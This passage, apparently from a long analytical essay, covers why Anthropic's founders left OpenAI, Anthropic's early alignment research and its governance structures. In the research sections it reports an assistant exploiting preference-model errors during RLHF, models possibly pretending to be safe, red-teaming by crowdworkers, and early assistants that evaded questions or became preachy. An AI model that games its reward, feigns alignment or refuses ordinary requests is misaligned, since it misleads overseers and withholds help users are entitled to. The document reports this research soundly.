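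The public evidence from the time fits this explanation. Clark and Olah announced their departures on Twitter around the time of OpenAI's statement. Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, who both went to Anthropic, left at about the same time. According to their LinkedIn profiles, Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, the engineer Nicholas Joseph in January 2021, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who had worked on policy there, in February. That brings the number of people named to eleven, and Hagey and Jin's count allows for one or two more.

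## The reasons Anthropic's founders have given

Anthropic's founders initially told the public that they had left to pursue a research plan. Dario Amodei first said plainly in a June 2026 interview that he had left because he could not trust the people he worked for. The quarrels were years old by then, but he had become willing to say more about them and had changed which of his several reasons he put first.

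### A research project, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI gave the first public explanation in its notice of 29 December 2020. It wrote that, according to the people leaving, their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI also quoted Amodei's farewell to the staff, in which he thanked Altman and said that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. This was courtesy after a difficult year, and it is weak evidence of what he thought.

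According to the notice, Mira Murati, who stayed, took charge of research, products and partnerships together. She said OpenAI would carefully put its models into products, which would give it "experience with safe deployment". In her view, selling products helps with safety, whereas the people who left apparently wanted less product work. They differed only in degree, because Amodei wrote in his farewell memo that a quarter of his ideal company would be devoted to the market.

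Outsiders had to guess at the reasons the founders didn't give. In a forum thread from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one commenter learned that Chris Olah and Jack Clark were also leaving and saw this as a sign that OpenAI was worse for AI risk than the commenter had thought.

Anthropic introduced itself on 28 May 2021, with $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems*, Anthropic (2021) listed the team's past research, including GPT-3 and learning from human preferences. The company planned to make large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and to build human feedback more tightly into their development. Amodei expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", which did not rule out products later. The announcement does not criticize OpenAI or mention it by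 name.

The Financial Times published a different account the same day. In *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, Waters and Kruppa (2021) cited two unnamed people familiar with the split, and reported that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment.

In March 2022, the founders gave their first long account of why they left, in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. Daniela Amodei said they had wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed on a vision of AI research and safety. Dario Amodei called the bet "scaling plus safety". He said they had been making it inside a larger organisation and came to want an organisation entirely devoted to it, which "could make all its strategic decisions with this bet in mind".

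That last phrase is as much about control as about research. He wanted every strategic decision to follow from his own bet, which politely implies that other people had been making those decisions.

At a conference in July 2023, Amodei gave a shorter version, which Fortune published as *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said a group at OpenAI had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that models also needed alignment because scale alone does not give them their values. He added, "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together."

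### Why scaling and safety went together

The founders' belief in combining scaling with safety is the most consistent part of their account. The argument for it rests partly on RLHF.

In Anthropic's *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders recorded in December 2024, one of them says that human feedback was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier language models "weren't smart enough" for the method to work. Safety researchers who wanted to train a model on people's judgements therefore had a reason to build a bigger one first. Another founder recalls that the scaling research began inside the safety team Dario Amodei had started at OpenAI, and that the team thought forecasting AI's progress would help people take safety seriously.

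In the 2022 interview, the Amodeis gave a second reason, that some problems appear only in large models. A model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Dario Amodei's example was adding two three-digit numbers, which a model with five billion parameters always gets wrong and one with a hundred billion gets right 70 or 80 percent of the time. If dangerous abilities can appear the same way, a laboratory that studies only small models will miss them. He compared the large model to infrastructure, like the computers it runs on, and thought its safety depended on what researchers did with it afterwards.

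Critics can reply that this argument lets a company build whatever it likes and call it safety research. The belief behind it also explains what the group wanted to do next much better than it explains why they could not do it at OpenAI. OpenAI was scaling too, with its leaders' support, and nobody had stopped the group from working on human feedback.

### Microsoft and commercialisation

Amodei himself came close to conceding this in a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said OpenAI had been coming round to scaling, and that safety "had always been part of OpenAI's messaging". He used the word "messaging" pointedly, as he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

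He also rejected two popular explanations. "People say we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft. False." He also denied that they had left because they disliked commercialisation. They had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI sold, and he had been involved in selling it. He said the disagreement had been over how to do these things.

His denial about Microsoft fits awkwardly with his remark, which Mowshowitz quotes from the New Yorker, that Microsoft's veto over mergers betrayed most of the charter. He gave Fridman little hint of how strongly he had objected, saying only that there had been many questions about "exactly how we do the deal".

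Still, both statements can be true. Amodei could have accepted Microsoft's money while objecting to the veto, and objecting even more to Altman's conduct over it. The dates also support him. The deal closed in the summer of 2019, he took a promotion that November, and he left a year later. He would hardly have accepted a bigger job at OpenAI if he had found the investment itself intolerable. The two people who spoke to the Financial Times said only that the differences came after the investment, which is compatible with his denial.

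Amodei's denial about commercialisation is less convincing. According to Long's summary of Roose, he resented the leadership's decision to commercialise OpenAI and thought it abandoned the founding idea of research free from the need to make money. In his farewell memo he accepted some role for the market, which suggests a middle position. So he was probably right to deny that he opposed commerce as such, but he left out how much the balance OpenAI had struck bothered him. By 2024 he also had a reason to leave this out, since Anthropic was selling its own chatbot.

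In his interview with Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei raised dishonesty only as a hypothetical. He said that if you have a vision, it is unproductive to argue with someone else's, and added, "You might think they're dishonest. Who knows?" He thought it better to take some people you trust and carry out your own vision, so that others copy whatever works. He called questions of who trusts whom "profoundly uninteresting".

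### The other founders

Dario Amodei has given most of the explanations, but his reasons are not necessarily those of the other founders. *Building Anthropic* is the best source for theirs. Its transcript does not label the speakers, though several are recognisable from what they say about themselves.

Jared Kaplan, the physics professor in the group, was convinced that AI's impact was growing very steeply and that the work needed too much capital to do at a university. He wanted to build an institution "with people that I trusted", and his explanation included no complaint about OpenAI. Daniela Amodei said the group felt they "couldn't keep doing what we were doing at the place we were doing it", but did not say why. In the same conversation, her brother complained about the technology industry in general, with its "same people" and "same attitude", and concluded that they had to set up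 the company themselves to avoid repeating the industry's mistakes.

One founder said that none of them had wanted to start a company and that it had felt like a duty. Another said that after GPT-3 they could see in 2020 what was coming, and that if they did not act together soon they would reach "the point of no return". This matches what one of the people who left told Hao about the rising cost of competing.

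One founder, probably Olah, though the transcript leaves some doubt, did not want to leave. He said he had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where he could concentrate on safety, but it became less of a good fit over time, and there were "some difficult decisions". He doubted that the world needed another AI laboratory, and after the group left he argued for a long time that they should set up a nonprofit for safety research. He went along partly because he "really trusted Dario and Daniela".

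Seven people resigned together, but if at least one of them was relying on the Amodeis' judgement, as his account suggests, then fewer than seven judged OpenAI's leaders independently. His account also makes the usual short description of why they left seem too simple. A profile of Olah in Fortune (2026) describes him and the others as leaving "over concerns about AI safety", but that is the journalist's wording rather than a quotation from him.

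Tom Brown has said little about why he left. In a 2025 interview that InfoCaptor transcribed as *Anthropic Co-founder*, he recalled that success had looked unlikely, with seven founders competing against OpenAI's billion dollars and "star power". That makes quick money an unconvincing motive. In *Building Anthropic*, a founder who is almost certainly Brown says he had joined OpenAI because he wanted to help with AI safety. He thought his mathematics was too weak, but people there told him he could contribute as an engineer.

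Clark has said more about OpenAI than about his own reasons for leaving. He described the countries plan on the record to Farrow and Marantz, and he clearly disapproved of it. But he stayed at OpenAI for three years after the plan, so it can hardly have been his only reason for leaving.

### Bloomberg, June 2026

Amodei gave his most direct explanation on 17 June 2026, in an interview with Emily Chang for Bloomberg's programme *The Circuit*. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) is a transcript of the extended version. When Chang asked what had really happened, he said that he and OpenAI's leaders had disagreed about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic also disagreed with him and with each other. He said it was hard to go on because he felt that he could not trust someone, that "their values are not what they say they are", and because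 he saw "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty".

He did not name Altman in this answer, but it was clear whom he meant. The shorter version makes a milder accusation. In Cockatoo's transcript of it, the phrase "disturbing patterns of behavior" is missing, and the remark about people not being honest is followed directly by the conclusion that this makes it hard to work with a company.

Much of his 2026 answer repeated what he had said before. In 2024 he had said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. Now he asked why anyone would argue with a person who has a different vision "and you don't trust them". That last clause is the main change in eighteen months. He had spoken since at least 2023 of how much the founders trusted each other, but he did not mention distrust of the other side until 2026.

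### The agreement not to criticise

He may have taken so long for a legal reason. Long reports that the two sides promised each other public restraint when they separated, while QbitAI lists such restraint only as a subject of the negotiations. Some later evidence is consistent with an agreement. In 2024, after a public row over the terms it had imposed on departing staff, OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the promise was mutual. That same year, an Anthropic co-founder wrote that Anthropic would keep honouring its own mutual agreements, but did not say who they were with.

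Neither company has published the terms, so it is unclear whom the agreement covers, how long it lasts or what counts as disparagement. The agreement would explain why the statements from 2021 to 2023 were so bland, and why Amodei spoke in careful hypotheticals with Fridman. It explains his 2026 answer less well. The promise may have expired by then, or he may have thought that leaving out Altman's name was enough, or he may have stopped caring.

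Ordinary prudence would also explain the founders' early silence. A new company that needs investors and staff gains little from a public fight with a famous former employer, and OpenAI did not want to publicize the quarrel either. Whatever the reason, the silence is not evidence that the founders trusted Altman in 2020.

The franker later accounts are also open to doubt, because Amodei now runs OpenAI's chief competitor, whose reputation for trustworthiness helps sell its products. Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic's internal brand strategy presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and others to tobacco companies. In early 2026, during a dispute over military contracts, he called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff and described a pattern of behaviour he had "seen often from Sam Altman". Someone in his position would be tempted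 to remember his departure as a stand against dishonesty, even if status and credit also played a part, as Hagey and Jin conclude they did.

His distrust predates the competition, though, and already appears in his notes from his OpenAI years. Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" in the notes, but they did find a long series of alleged deceptions, many of them minor on their own.

### Trust, not safety?

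Some headlines in June 2026 summarized the Bloomberg interview as "trust, not safety", while Business Today's report on it said that concerns about safety and governance had led Amodei to leave. The headlines are closer to what he said, since he called the safety disagreements insufficient. But he meant that trust was the decisive reason, and the headlines imply that safety played no part.

The merge-and-assist clause shows why safety and trust are hard to separate. According to the New Yorker, Amodei had won the argument over the policy before he found the contract that undercut it. The promise was about safety, but the way it was undercut also made it a matter of trust. Amodei had learned that winning a safety argument with Altman might not change anything.

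The GPT-3 customer lists fit the same pattern if Amodei's suspicions were right, but other grievances do not. Altman's conflicting promises about who would lead OpenAI gave Amodei a reason to distrust him that had little to do with any safety measure, and the Obama meeting had nothing to do with safety. Distrust of Altman can therefore be separated from concern about safety in some of the disputes, but not in those that bear most on whether OpenAI would keep its public commitments.

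Ilya Sutskever reached a similar view, and he is a better witness than another of Anthropic's founders would be. He had taken the other side on the countries plan, was never close friends with Amodei, and stayed at OpenAI after the split. In 2023 he compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. Farrow and Marantz quote his conclusion that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever has since founded his own AI company, but he was still OpenAI's chief scientist when he put the memos together.

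There is reason to doubt Amodei's claim that safety disagreements alone would not have driven him out. The claim is convenient for a chief executive whose own employees disagree with him about safety. It also fits poorly with his demand for a safety veto over product releases, because someone content to lose safety arguments to an honest boss has little need of a veto. He may have wanted the veto only because he no longer believed what Altman told him, but it would have been just as useful against an honest chief executive who wanted to release a product despite safety objections.

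## Anthropic's first research, 2021 to 2022

Anthropic kept working on human feedback in its first papers, which suggests that its founders had not left OpenAI because they had lost faith in the method. In December 2021 the company published its first research, on how to build a chat assistant that behaves as people would want. In April 2022 it published a long study of RLHF. Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, is a version of RLHF in which a language model does some of the judging in place of people.

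Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah are listed as authors on all three papers. This proves little by itself, since Anthropic's author lists are very long, but the notes on who did what are more informative. For Constitutional AI, Kaplan developed the main ideas, Brown led the work on running the models efficiently, and McCandlish and Amodei led the development of the reinforcement learning software. Amodei's involvement in this work while he was chief executive suggests that he had not rejected RLHF.

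The founders also kept talking to researchers elsewhere. In their first paper they thank Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, who were both at OpenAI, for comments on a draft, and Paul Christiano for helpful discussions.

### The helpful, honest and harmless assistant

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues called an AI system aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They knew the words were vague and could conflict, as when somebody asks for help building a bomb, but they thought the three covered most of what people want from an AI system. They also thought that most alignment research was either narrow or speculative, and that capable language models now let researchers attempt the general problem directly.

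Anthropic's researchers trained seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. The largest was less than a third the size of GPT-3. The models shared the same design, so the researchers could test whether a safety method worked better or worse as models grew, which mattered because the founders' bet on "scaling plus safety" depended on the result.

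The simplest method Anthropic's researchers tried needed no training. They wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A language model continues in the style of the text it has just read, so it will usually write the next conversation in the same manner. None of the fourteen showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompted models often refused such requests anyway.

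The prompt worked better on larger models. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones when they weren't given the prompt. Adding it reduced toxicity, and when the researchers gave the models toxic openings to continue, the reduction was greatest for the largest models. On programming tests, small models did worse with the prompt and the two largest did slightly better. Researchers call a loss of ability caused by safety measures an "alignment tax", and the large models showed almost none.

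A prompt that long takes up more than half of the 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) that these models could read at once. Askell and colleagues therefore devised context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though the prompt were always there:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The loss L reaches zero when the new model without the prompt gives every continuation the same probability as the original model with the prompt. Training on the prompt as one more piece of text has a different effect, which the researchers illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but training on the list does not make a model likely to start a new page with 64. Distillation slightly reduced quality, and contractors preferred the model with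 the full prompt about 53 percent of the time.

The part of the paper most relevant to RLHF compares imitation with preference modelling. For each task, the researchers trained one copy of a model to imitate the good example in each pair and another to score the good example above the bad one, then tested how well each copy could pick out good examples it had not seen. On tasks with degrees of quality, such as the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected at OpenAI, the scoring model did much better, and the gap tended to grow with model size. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, the two performed about equally well. A scoring model can learn from bad examples as well as good ones, while an imitating model has to learn from either a few excellent examples or many mediocre ones.

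Askell and colleagues called this encouraging for alignment work based on human preferences, but they were concerned about the cost of collecting human comparisons. To reduce the number needed, they first trained preference models (Anthropic's name for reward models) on millions of public examples, including Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism. Large models trained this way then learned new preferences from fewer comparisons, and the benefit was greatest when they had only about 500 pairs to learn from.

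Contractors' ratings of the models rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly moved. The researchers believed the 52-billion-parameter model was still better, and blamed the plateau on the contractors' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, ordinary raters were already struggling to tell good models apart in 2021.

### RLHF with two aims

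In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic applied the full RLHF method to its assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, and chose between two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or for help with any text task and picked the better answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful answer.

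Unlike OpenAI's summarisation team, Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose them by reading some of their conversations instead of checking their choices. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent in the OpenAI project, although the tasks were different. The researchers hoped that a larger and more varied dataset would make up for this, and gathered about 162,000 comparisons, roughly two and a half times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had for Reddit summaries.

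They also began collecting comparisons on new versions of the assistant as they trained them. A preference model is least reliable on excellent answers because it was trained on few of them, and RLHF pushes the assistant to write answers that the preference model rates as excellent. So about once a week, for about five weeks, the team gave crowdworkers the best assistant it could train, added their new comparisons to the old ones and retrained both models. This was partly a return to the 2017 approach, which OpenAI's summarisation team had given up.

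The updated assistants did better, but their training had also used more data and better settings. To rule out those explanations, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on datasets of the same size, about 44,000 comparisons. One dataset came entirely from the earliest models, and the other was an even mixture that included answers from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

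#### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted badly. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than random guessing at picking the harmless answer, and the reverse was also true. Early assistants recommended therapy when users showed even slight displeasure.

The researchers traced much of this to their own data collection. Refusing to answer is nearly always harmless, and it is far easier for a model to learn than being useful. Because the red-teamers had picked the worse answer at each turn, the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. For the time being, they trained on more helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem. The conflict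 between helpfulness and harmlessness was also weaker in larger preference models, which performed better on the mixed data.

#### Reward and distance

The paper's most mathematical finding concerns how far a model has to move from its starting point to earn a given reward. For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The researchers' explanation depends on the changes being small. If training changes the probability of each answer y from π₀(y) to π₀(y) + δ(y), then

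reward gain = Σ δ(y) r(y)

D_KL ≈ ½ Σ δ(y)² / π₀(y)

Doubling every δ doubles the reward gain and quadruples the divergence. So if a model has gained one point of reward at a divergence of 2, it should have gained two points at a divergence of 8. This rule could help a laboratory predict the result of an expensive training run, or notice when a run is behaving oddly. The researchers also speculated that in this range RLHF mostly brings out abilities the model already had rather than teaching it new ones.

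They report that the divergence typically stayed below 100. Even at a divergence of 5, a typical answer from the trained model is about 150 times more likely than it was before training. The changes are therefore hard to call small over much of that range, and the pattern may be more reliable than the explanation for it.

Bai and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the original model at 0.001, compared with 0.05 in OpenAI's main summarisation runs, and suspected that they could have dropped it. To test for over-optimisation, they split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained assistants to score well on one of the two. The two preference models agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit its mistakes. With larger preference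 models, the scores diverged later. The check costs less than hiring people to judge every stage of training, but it can miss errors that both preference models share.

#### What happened to other abilities

RLHF made small models worse at standard tests of knowledge and common sense. It improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no worked examples, and made little difference when it did. Models already specialised in Python followed the same pattern on programming problems, although the crowdworkers' conversations contained almost no code. The gains were modest, and giving the large Python model a good prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

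The researchers concluded that anyone who studied only small models could wrongly decide that alignment makes AI worse. This was good evidence for the founders' view that safety work needs large models. However, almost all the feedback was on answers from 52-billion-parameter models. The small models were therefore learning from judgements of text quite unlike their own, which may explain some of their drop in performance.

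The team did not expect RLHF to solve every problem, and thought other methods would work better for honesty. Crowdworkers seldom checked facts and often preferred answers with dead web links. The preference model scored one invented answer about American presidential elections, which was fluent but subtly wrong, well above an honest "I don't know."

Anthropic's researchers saw InstructGPT, OpenAI's closest equivalent, as similar work without the training for harmlessness. By then, the two companies were working on almost the same problem and using similar tools.

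### Constitutional AI

The assistant's evasiveness led directly to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues set out to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They wanted to do this without any human labels for harmfulness, so they had a language model apply a short list of written principles, the "constitution", instead.

The process begins with an assistant that has been trained with RLHF only to be helpful and will therefore help with nearly anything. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The same model then criticises its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and rewrites it. In the rewritten answer, the assistant calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The model criticises and rewrites its answer four times for each prompt,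 usually with a different principle each time. The researchers ran about 183,000 red-teaming prompts through the process, more than three quarters of them written by a model, and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers together with ordinary helpful ones.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the new model writes two answers, A and B, to a harmful prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, is given both answers and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. It assigns a probability to choosing each answer, and the researchers rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the label is a 0.75 probability that A is better. A preference model is then trained on about 183,000 of these AI labels for harmlessness and 135,000 human labels for helpfulness,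 and the rest of the training is ordinary RLHF.

Bai and colleagues also had the feedback model write out its reasoning before it chose. This made it better at spotting harm but badly overconfident. Its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on these labels gave extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6, so a label of 0.98 became 0.6.

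Crowdworkers judged the 52-billion-parameter assistants trained this way less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new assistants almost never evaded a question. With too much training, they became preachy and would, for example, end an answer about racism by telling the user, "You are valued exactly as you are."

The comparison was unfair to human feedback, though, as the researchers more or less acknowledge. The human labels came from the earlier project, whose crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive answers. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question whenever two were equally harmless. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore tested against a standard it hadn't been trained to meet. The experiment shows that AI labels written to the new standard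 beat human labels collected under the old one. People working from the new instructions might have done as well, but their labels would have cost much more.

Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores, though the researchers thought it made the answers more varied. The model's criticisms of its own answers were often wrong or exaggerated, and a large model did almost as well when it rewrote its answers without criticizing them first. The researchers kept the criticisms partly because they let people see some of the model's reasoning.

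Constitutional AI builds on RLHF, although people no longer judge what is harmful. The process starts from a model trained with RLHF, keeps people as the judges of helpfulness and leaves the training procedure unchanged. Bai and colleagues say that it "improves upon, and partially replaces" RLHF, and they link it to the earlier proposals for amplification and debate. They also saw a danger in reducing the need for human feedback, because a company could then release a system that few people had watched closely.

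Anthropic still trains Claude, its commercial assistant, with a constitution. The version published in January 2026 is a long essay that explains the company's reasons, whereas the 2022 experiment used short instructions. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers, as the feedback model did in 2022.

### Interpretability and oversight

Olah's group tried to understand how models work internally. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began to reverse-engineer small versions of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A March 2022 study in the group's *Transformer Circuits Thread* examined "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The researchers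 argued that these components account for much of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. The founders thought that training an assistant required this kind of research. When it raised $580 million in 2022, Anthropic said it wanted tools for looking inside models "to be confident that the safeguards actually work". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that if RLHF and its successors produce a model that passes every test, the model may be safe or may be pretending to be, and its behaviour alone may not be enough to tell which.

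Anthropic also began experiments on scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts, who can check the results afterwards. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF, and 100 without it. On specialist exam questions, people alone got 57 percent right, the model at its best 66 percent, and people using the model 75 percent. On questions about a long story, with five minutes to answer, the figures were 49, 67 and 77 percent. The test was easier than real oversight because participants learned the correct answer after each question. The results also cover only eight people, because the researchers excluded two who outscored the model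 unaided. Even at the highest confidence the scale allowed, the group was wrong on 19 percent of the exam questions. The researchers expected future oversight methods to build on RLHF, since a person who judges well with a model's help can give better feedback for training the next one.

### Anthropic's publications by subject

A rough count gives some idea of how Anthropic divided its attention. It covers papers and research essays from 2021 and 2022 written mainly by Anthropic staff, sorted by the subject of their main experiment or argument. It leaves out videos, software, and papers led by other organisations.

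| Subject | Number | What the publications cover |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | Transformer circuits; induction heads; a design for more readable neurons; an informal note on method; toy models of how networks pack several concepts into one neuron |
| Human feedback and assistants | 3 | The assistant prompt; RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness; Constitutional AI |
| Red-teaming | 2 | Attacks by crowdworkers; tests written by language models |
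| Oversight | 2 | Sandwiching; whether models can tell when their own answers are right |
| Scaling | 1 | The effect of repeated training data |
| Societal effects | 1 | Sudden, unpredictable abilities in large models |

That makes fourteen publications, two from December 2021 and twelve from 2022. Although interpretability comes first, several of the other papers relied on RLHF because their experiments required an assistant already trained with human feedback. Anthropic said that Constitutional AI and the tests written by language models "would not have been possible without prior work on RLHF".

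Some of the sorting is also arbitrary. The Constitutional AI paper lists better supervision as its first motive, so it could go under oversight, which would leave only two papers under human feedback. Interpretability would have four without the informal note. A minor publication may also be missing.

A more serious weakness of counting papers is that a short essay on neurons counts as much as a project that occupied much of the company for months. The count doesn't measure staff time or computing power. It also leaves out nearly everything Anthropic did to make its models more capable, because the company generally does not publish such work for fear of speeding up its competitors. The table therefore shows reasonably well which safety subjects interested the founders, but it is poor evidence of how they divided their time between safety and other work.

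### The case for studying the largest models

Anthropic planned from the start to work on large models. At its launch, it said it would spend the money it had raised on "computationally-intensive research". *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, gives its fullest argument for working on large models.

Anthropic repeated the Amodeis' earlier point that small models do not show some dangers, and said that some may appear only in systems close to human ability. It also argued that methods such as debate and Constitutional AI need a model good enough to criticise an answer. It said researchers have to know how a safety method changes as models grow, because the models they worry about do not exist yet. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that people would want proof and that it would come only from large models. It also said a safety-minded company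 has to know how to build new research into real systems quickly.

The early papers give safety researchers good reason to use large models, but they do not establish that researchers need the largest models or must build their own. Askell and colleagues could not have found that the alignment tax disappears in large models without training some, and the models in the Constitutional AI experiments got better at recognising harm as they grew. But Anthropic got these results with 52 billion parameters, when Google and OpenAI were using larger models for similar work, and Olah's group learned a good deal from very small ones.

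One objection to such research is that it also makes AI more powerful and more profitable. Askell and colleagues conceded in 2021 that their comparisons of training methods could help people who did not care about safety. The objection is hardest to answer for RLHF, because training a model to do what people ask also makes it worth paying for. In the April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues observed that aligned models are easier to use and to release than raw ones, and they published their helpfulness data.

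Anthropic accepted that this was a trade-off, but argued that vital safety work would slow down dramatically if the most cautious researchers only studied outdated models. It said RLHF was safety research because later safety techniques grew out of it, and that showing companies how alignment makes a model more valuable gives them a reason to invest in alignment. It also promised to make a public commitment to build models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. This commitment became the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said that if alignment proved close to impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and call for a halt.

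Andy Matuschak called the essay "awfully unpersuasive" in his notes on it, titled *Anthropic*. He pointed out that the founders, the funders, the employees and the company itself would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, which the essay did not discuss. It also did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. The complaint about incentives is strong because every part of Anthropic's answer relies on its own judgement about when to hold back, and a company whose investors expect growth would find it hard to announce that its product should not exist.

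The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it once held back a model, at some sacrifice. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Amodei had wanted OpenAI to hold back GPT-3 in much the same way. OpenAI had the large models, human feedback and researchers needed for the work in Anthropic's early papers, but he lacked the authority there to keep a finished model off the market.

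## The governance Anthropic built and how it has changed

At Anthropic, the founders could decide who would have that authority. If governance drove them out of OpenAI, the rules of their own company should address their complaints about OpenAI. Three of those rules do, at least in part. The founders made Anthropic a public-benefit corporation in 2021. In 2023 they added a trust with no financial stake in the company, which appoints most of its directors, and a published policy that requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. In 2026 Anthropic loosened the policy and gave its founders a controlling vote.

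### The company of 2021

Stockholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and can remove or sue them, so directors have good reason to put profit first. Delaware law lets the directors of a public-benefit corporation weigh profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity.

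Anthropic's legal form is a weak answer to the worry that commercial pressure would override safety. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its own account of the structure, that this form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. OpenAI's rules in 2020 were stricter, because a nonprofit controlled the company and investors' returns were capped.

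The founders left a company with strong formal rules and set up one with looser rules. That makes more sense if they thought OpenAI's rules were good but its leaders didn't keep them than if their main complaint was the rules themselves. Amodei had drawn that conclusion from the dispute over the merge-and-assist clause.

The founders did plan something stronger. Anthropic's documents for its first investment round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect some of the directors, but not before 2023. This is good evidence that the founders were thinking about governance, because it dates from soon after they left OpenAI, when they had no product and little public reputation to protect. But they gave up little at first by promising this, since the committee would have no power for two years.

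### A trust to appoint the board

In 2023 Anthropic turned the planned committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock, Class T, which they use to elect and remove directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority of the board within four years.

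Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene in rare decisions rather than ordinary business. One such decision would be whether to test a new model carefully for catastrophic risks when a rival might get to market first.

The trust also lets outsiders find out what the company's leaders are doing. OpenAI's board had learned late of Altman's pact with Brockman and Sutskever. Anthropic's trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, though the company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also notify them before certain major steps. One of these is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops (2026) in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

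The trustees are only partly independent, though. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Morley and colleagues note that the trustees must first consult the directors and the chief executive, the people they are supposed to check.

The first trustees included Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. An outside critic complained in a post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that the trust had replaced neither.

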